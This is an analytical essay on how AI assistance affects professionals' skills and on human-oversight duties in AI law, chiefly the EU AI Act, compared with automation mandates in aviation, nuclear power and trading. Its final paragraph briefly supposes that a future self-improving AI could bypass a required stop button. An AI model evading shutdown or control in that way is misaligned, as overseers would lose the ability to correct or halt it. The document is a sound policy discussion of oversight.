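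There is much better evidence on how AI in radiology helps patients than on how it affects radiologists. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Less reading also means less practice, but the trial's three analyses did not test how well the radiologists read scans without AI. Other experiments found that readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, an effect called automation bias that can mislead even readers whose own skill is intact.

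### Programmers who were learning something new

The endoscopists already knew how to find adenomas. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) instead studied people who were still learning a skill. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and they had known in advance that there would be a quiz.

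Participants who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who wrote the code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment, thinks the people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them themselves.

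The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
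| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, so they learned about as much as those without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant themselves. People who ask for explanations may be more curious or better programmers to begin with, so telling everyone to do so might not raise scores to the same level.

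Engineer's Codex, a software blog, makes two fair criticisms: the highest score comes from only two people, and the experiment measured what people absorbed from a short tutorial, which is hardly a professional skill. It also argues that the quiz favoured the group without AI because it did not test writing code. This is less convincing, since people who had written less code would probably not have done better at writing it unaided.

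In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses, then tested whether they understood the program they had made. Some students had an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the rest had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The agent's users built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who pasted in the instructions and automatically accepted every edit tended to understand their code least.

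All the students then had to add features to their programs using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did little better than the others, although they started with better code. With the agent, novices' first programs had been as accurate as those of more skilled students, but the novices understood their programs less well. An employer who looked only at the finished programs could not tell which students were able to check them.

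These experiments lasted a few hours at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she looked for traces it might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with less debugging. For most users, stronger traces went with slightly slower improvement after ChatGPT appeared. Each standard deviation increase in the traces went with a reduction of about 6 per cent of the average gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear link. Among recent entrants to one such contest, a larger shift towards this style of practice went with somewhat better results.

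Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their practice for them and admit those who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but a programmer who was simply improving would produce some of the same evidence.

### Lawyers and writers who gained

The most encouraging result for professionals comes from a trial of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The economist David Autor and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group an AI drafting tool for three months. According to AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, two raters were to score each piece of work without knowing who had produced it. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the lawyers who had used AI still did better than the others when working without it, by 0.32 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move an average lawyer to about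 the 63rd percentile.

The senior lawyers kept most of this advantage. The juniors had improved more than the seniors while they had the tool, but showed no average gain without it, although more of them did well than in the control group and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Three months is too short to show whether the weaker juniors would catch up.

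About 100 law students took part in a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Some used AI in the early stages of a legal project and then had to continue without it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that early use still helped them after they lost access. But the students were working on the same project throughout, so AI may have improved their grasp of that problem without making them better lawyers.

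*Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI improved more than people who practised alone, although they put in less effort. People who only saw a cover letter written by AI, and could not edit it, improved just as much, so the benefit apparently came from seeing a good example.

Call-centre workers had a similar chance to learn from AI's suggestions. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which the workers still handled chats faster during AI outages than before the system arrived.

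Students do not always learn from AI's answers, however. In another experiment that Yao cites, high school pupils with ordinary ChatGPT got grades 48 per cent better in maths practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. Those given AI did worse and gave up more often once they lost access to it.

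These results conflict less than they seem to. A person can study a cover letter or a legal draft as an example, and an experienced lawyer can tell what is good about the draft. A box around a polyp shows an experienced doctor where to look this time, but may teach them very little about searching for polyps. People also seem to learn less when they can get the answer without working on the problem.

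### Planned practice without AI

Nobody appears to have published a trial of planned practice without AI for people who normally work with it, though the idea is popular among doctors. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and to track doctors' performance with and without it separately. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees. Bainbridge proposed much the same remedy for plant operators.

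The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Its doctors already did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI, and they still found fewer adenomas. If AI made them search less attentively, they might need feedback on what they missed, for instance from a colleague who reviewed the recordings. A trial could randomly assign doctors to AI-free weeks with such feedback, AI-free weeks alone or AI use throughout, then test them all without AI.

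### How this compares with the evidence on pilots

The programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on finding errors, much as the airline pilots in NASA's simulator struggled to work out which instrument had failed. The AI research has a clear advantage over the pilot studies because several experiments randomly assigned people to use AI. But the longest randomized trial of professionals lasted three months, while the pilots had spent years with automation. In a short trial, researchers may miss slow decay, or mistake the awkwardness of losing a familiar tool for a lasting loss of skill.

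AI tools also change much faster than autopilots, so results from one generation of tools may not hold for the next. Both groups in the noughts and crosses experiment used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model when Balepur and colleagues published their results in July 2026. A better tool might explain its work more clearly, or it might make fewer mistakes and give people less reason to check.

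None of these studies tests a legal mandate. The programmers could ignore their assistant, and the Norwegian doctors had to switch the system on themselves. The Polish clinics came closest to requiring use because their system turned on automatically on certain days, but this was part of a research trial, and the doctors could ignore the boxes on the screen. If a health service made such a system compulsory in some hospitals a year before others, researchers could compare how doctors' unaided detection rates changed in each group.

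## Human oversight duties in AI law and what earlier mandates suggest

Laws on stability control, collision warnings and trading halts require an automated system and then specify how far people may interfere with it. Most new AI laws instead let organisations use AI on condition that a person oversees it.

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious of the AI laws that require human oversight. Its oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect on skill or safety. Older automation mandates give some idea of which duties are likely to work.

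### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, policing or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The Act divides oversight between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

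Providers have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, they must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
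- stop it with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The human oversight duty is a kind of duty to fit, but what the provider must fit is a means of overriding the machine. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border forces.

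Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If deployers have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. The article does not specify how much competence is enough or require any test or regular practice.

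Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026, because legislators wanted to reduce the burden on smaller firms. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses that they now run less risk if an individual employee knows too little about AI.

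The same law postponed the oversight duties, because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | In force, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of systems with a purpose listed in Annex III (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of systems in products covered by Annex I (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

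Many systems will remain exempt from these duties for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Cars and aircraft fall under their own product laws, which are due to add similar requirements later, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group.

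The exemption for older systems could help researchers separate the effect of the law from that of the technology. They could compare how many errors overseers catch with exempt and new systems, before and after December 2027. The comparison would be imperfect because newer systems will probably also be better. Researchers would also have to start measuring within the next year.

### American bills and the British call for control

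American lawmakers have mostly approached oversight one sector at a time. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts their "human-in-the-loop" proposals into four types.

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Some human involvement in the decision | Virginia law on criminal justice decisions, 2025 |
| Worker in command | A right to reject, modify or override the output | Federal Right to Override Act for healthcare workers, proposed in 2025 |
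| More weight for the worker's evaluation | A reviewer who gathers independent evidence | California bill on hiring, firing and promotion, 2026 |
| Protected tasks | Certain tasks that AI may not do | Illinois bill on nursing assessments and triage, 2026 |

The wording makes a large practical difference. A glance at the screen might satisfy a law that requires only "human involvement". Some bills would let a business use AI on a healthcare document without disclosing it, provided a person had reviewed the document. State laws also differ on how much the machine may do. A 2025 Texas law bans the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, while Washington allows it if a physician reviews the denial.

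A right to override may be of little use to workers whose employer measures how fast they clear cases. One California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also prohibited performance targets that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations, but that language was removed. Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which might reduce the pressure malpractice law puts on doctors to defer to AI.

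Only the bills that reserve tasks for people would also keep those people in practice, more or less by accident. A nurse who must carry out triage personally will stay used to doing it, but patients could not benefit from a machine that did it better.

Britain's government has so far called for human control of AI but has not legislated for it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, built on four guardrails. The one closest to Article 14 is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and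 away from bad actors.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that can improve itself without human direction, which is a different problem from an official approving a benefits decision. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations". According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also sees no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems. The government is therefore asking for more control than its experts can yet promise.

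### The case that oversight duties fail

In some American courts, judges see an algorithm's estimate of risk before deciding whether to release a defendant. Lawmakers often accept such tools because a person makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that rely on this arrangement. He concluded that it rests on a false assumption, since most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking expected of them. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that mention research usually acknowledge that people rely too much on algorithms.

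Green argues that such a policy can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who approved the output, much as Elish describes in her account of the moral crumple zone. Green would instead make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

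Green's critique is most convincing against laws like Virginia's that require little more than a person's involvement. But an overseer who catches a quarter of the errors may still be worth having if they seldom change a correct decision to a wrong one. Green also wrote before the EU settled the final text of the AI Act, which at least requires overseers to have training and authority.

The Act also acknowledges that overseers may defer too much to AI systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but they doubt that regulators can easily enforce the provision. The provision makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the deployer largely controls many of the causes, such as workload, tiredness and poor training. A provider might simply add a warning to the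 manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that deployers should share the duty.

A breach would be difficult to prove because awareness is a state of mind. An overseer who approves one wrong decision may have been biased, badly informed or unlucky, and establishing bias normally takes many decisions and often an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for decisions made suspiciously fast.

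In many cases people also disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI system selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's. If the provider treats anything below 80 per cent as a sign of unfairness, the selection fails the provider's test. An overseer might still think the selection fair because the difference is only one person. It would be hard to tell whether the overseer's decision to accept it showed automation bias or good judgement.

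Overseers could also trust a system too little. A provider that fears a fine could design its system to make overseers doubt it, and they might then reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, rather than to automation bias alone.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and this may cover some systems whose human overseers approve everything. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score, even if a person at the lender had the power to decide. An AI system could therefore have overseers who meet every requirement of the AI Act and still produce automated decisions under data protection law.

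In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, criticises several common assumptions, including that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case, and that the person will have real authority. In one of its examples, police officers in Durham, in the north of England, had the final say over suspects but frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending. In another, England's exam regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

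The EDPS also cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which happened after an automatic system pushed the nose down. It attributes them partly to overreliance on automation, but it also says the pilots had come to distrust the system and struggled to override it because they had too little information and training. This supports explaining a system to its overseers more than it supports warning them about automation bias. Individual failures like these cannot show how often oversight succeeds, because the mistakes that overseers catch seldom become widely known.

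### The case for taking the human out

If people are such poor overseers, the law could instead remove them. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that where AI outperforms people, lawmakers should sometimes give citizens a right to it, require organisations to use it and even forbid human intervention. Lobel thinks debates about AI hold it to a double standard, because lawmakers look at its failures in isolation rather than comparing it with the people who would otherwise do the job. That comparison should cover accuracy, how many people each can serve, how easily anyone can explain and trace its mistakes, how fast it improves, and who is liable.

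California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, and the governor vetoed both. Lobel approves of the 2023 veto, partly because a person who can override a safe truck may make it less safe. Supporters of the bill also wanted to protect truckers' jobs. Lobel regards job loss as a real problem, but one separate from safety.

Lobel's chief precedent is the rule that lets aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart vertically at high altitude. Under that rule, pilots are expected to use the autopilot only in level cruise and may take over in turbulence, so Lobel misreads it when she describes it as an established "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule for the riskiest conditions in commercial aviation. Trading halts and the first moments of a reactor shutdown fit her argument much better, because the people on the spot may not override them. In both cases,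 an automatic system takes a narrow action when a measurement crosses a threshold that people set in advance.

Lobel's argument has stronger support in medicine. She points to AI systems that diagnose some conditions, such as skin cancer, breast cancer and retinal diseases, more accurately than doctors.

Suppose an AI system is right in 80 per cent of cases and a physician in 50 per cent. A physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would always end up with their own diagnosis, and so would be right only 50 per cent of the time. Overseers can improve on the system's accuracy only if they can tell in which disagreements it is wrong.

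But a test on simulated cases or stored images covers only part of a doctor's work. A real patient may leave out a symptom, deteriorate while waiting for a test or never come back for the result. A generalist in a hospital can also ask a specialist about a hard case. Above all, studies that find AI more accurate than doctors compare the two working separately, while the case for removing the physician depends on comparing the AI alone with the AI overseen by a physician.

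Green and Lobel both think lawmakers should ask whether putting a person in the loop helps before requiring it. They disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of high-stakes government decisions, whereas Lobel thinks delay also leads to deaths. Lobel's position is stronger where everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, as in diagnosis, and weaker for decisions such as sentencing, where accuracy is only part of what people want.

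### Practice and proof of competence

Having overseers do some of the work without AI could make them more capable. The link between pilots' recent practice and their precision supports this moderately well. But the research on pilots mostly measured how well they handled the controls, while an AI overseer mainly has to notice mistakes. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate also fell even though they regularly worked without AI.

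Unaided work looks more promising if someone checks it. A benefits officer could decide every tenth claim before seeing the system's recommendation, and a colleague could then review the claims where the officer's decision differed from the recommendation. The officer would get practice and feedback, and the employer would learn whether the officer could still do the job.

A law could also require proof that overseers can do the task. The closest precedent is the annual operating test for American reactor operators. It shows that such a requirement is workable for a small, full-time profession, but it is weak evidence that testing prevents accidents, because nobody has compared tested crews with untested ones.

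NASA's simulator experiment is a better guide to what to test. Most of the pilots could fly well enough by hand but trusted a faulty altimeter. An examiner who watched them fly only with working instruments would have missed this. A useful test for AI overseers would therefore mix known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they caught. EU regulators could interpret the "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires to include passing such a test, although the weakening of Article 4 suggests that legislators have little interest in it.

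### Records of overrides

Experience with aircraft collision warnings strongly supports recording what people do with a machine's advice. Monitoring revealed pilots' weak responses and the equipment's failures to reverse a dangerous instruction. Without such records, regulators would have had to learn about both problems mainly from accidents and pilots' reports.

In the same records, the share of European pilots who appeared to do the opposite of what they were told depended almost entirely on how they were counted. A low override rate for an AI system can also mislead, since it could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

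Regulators would need to know whether each override was correct, because an overseer who overrides more often can make the results worse. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. One overseer makes 50 overrides, correcting 20 errors but reversing 30 good decisions, which leaves 60 wrong. Another makes only 20, correcting 15 errors and reversing 5 good decisions, which leaves 40 wrong.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not require the logs to include the overseer's response. Six months may also be too short to reveal a pattern in decisions that an overseer makes only occasionally. Somebody also has to read the records, and at Knight Capital nobody acted on the automatic emails.

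### Off switches and time to respond

Stability control suggests a compromise between forcing people to use a system and leaving its use to habit. The system stays on by default, but people can switch it off temporarily. The evidence for this compromise is modest, because the US road safety regulator had no figures to show that an off switch keeps annoyed drivers from disabling the system permanently. Volkswagen's records on emergency braking suggest that an off switch does little harm when people accept the system. People dislike lane keeping much more, and many switch it off repeatedly.

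This design suits a machine that is nearly always better on than off. Few AI systems that assess people have met that standard. Unlike stability control, an AI recommendation that appears by default may also sway reviewers before they form their own view. For a hiring tool, it may be wiser to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has made a provisional choice. California's bill on employment decisions would partly serve the same purpose by making reviewers compile their own evidence.

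The principle of guaranteeing a minimum time to respond has strong support. Reactor design rules already give operators time to understand a problem before the plant depends on their response. Support for any specific length of time is weak, since the American nuclear regulator soon agreed that its own 20-minute rule for emergency pumps was arbitrary.

Having time is also not enough for people who have misunderstood the situation. The pilots of Air France 447 had more than four minutes before the crash, and the operators at Three Mile Island took over two hours to close off the leaking valve.

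In offices, the caseload usually determines how much time an overseer has for each case. Someone who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. A regulator could ask deployers how many planted errors their staff catch at their actual working pace, rather than set one time per case for every job. If staff catch almost none, the regulator could refuse to count the arrangement as oversight.

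### Where the analogy weakens

These comparisons are more reliable about people than about machines, because the machines differ far more than the people do. Bainbridge's point that nobody can keep an effective watch for long on a display where little happens should apply to an AI system as well as to a chemical plant.

Stability control and collision warnings each do one narrow job, so engineers can describe most of the ways each fails, and regulators can write a repeatable test. They may still miss something. American rules had required collision warnings in large airliners for years before the system failed to reverse its instructions over Überlingen.

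General AI systems, such as chatbots and the agents built on them, change much more often. An overseer who has learned to spot one version's typical mistakes may find that the next version makes different ones. A list of exercises like the one for reactor operators might be out of date within months. Deployers would need to retest their overseers after every significant update. Formal examinations would be expensive, but tests in which software planted errors for overseers to catch would be fairly cheap.

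General systems also act across many kinds of work, whereas a reactor operator's licence covers a single facility. Someone who supervises an agent that drafts contracts and changes a company's accounts would need to understand both law and bookkeeping. The AI Act eases this problem by tying many of its duties to a system's purpose, so the overseer of a hiring system has to know about hiring. Khan similarly expects that the strongest protections may come from detailed rules for individual sectors.

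The analogy is weakest where AI is better at the task than its overseer. Aircraft collision warnings may rest on better data than the air traffic controller has, so the law requires pilots to obey them. That is reasonable because engineers can calculate in advance whether a climb will avoid a collision, and pilots can see whether they are climbing. No equivalent calculation exists for an unusual diagnosis, and a physician who is right less often than the AI will not find most of its mistakes by redoing its work.

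A physician who cannot outperform an AI system at diagnosis can still check, for example, whether it used the right patient's records, whether a second, independently developed system agrees, and whether a risky treatment can wait for another test. These checks require different skills from diagnosis, and an overseer could practise them even if the AI kept improving.

All the earlier mandates also assumed that the off switch would work. A stability control system, for example, cannot try to stop a driver from turning it off. The British government fears that future AI may improve itself in ways that people cannot be sure of controlling. The stop button that Article 14 requires would be little use against a system that could bypass it. The history of autopilots, trading halts and reactors does not show how to train someone to oversee such a system.
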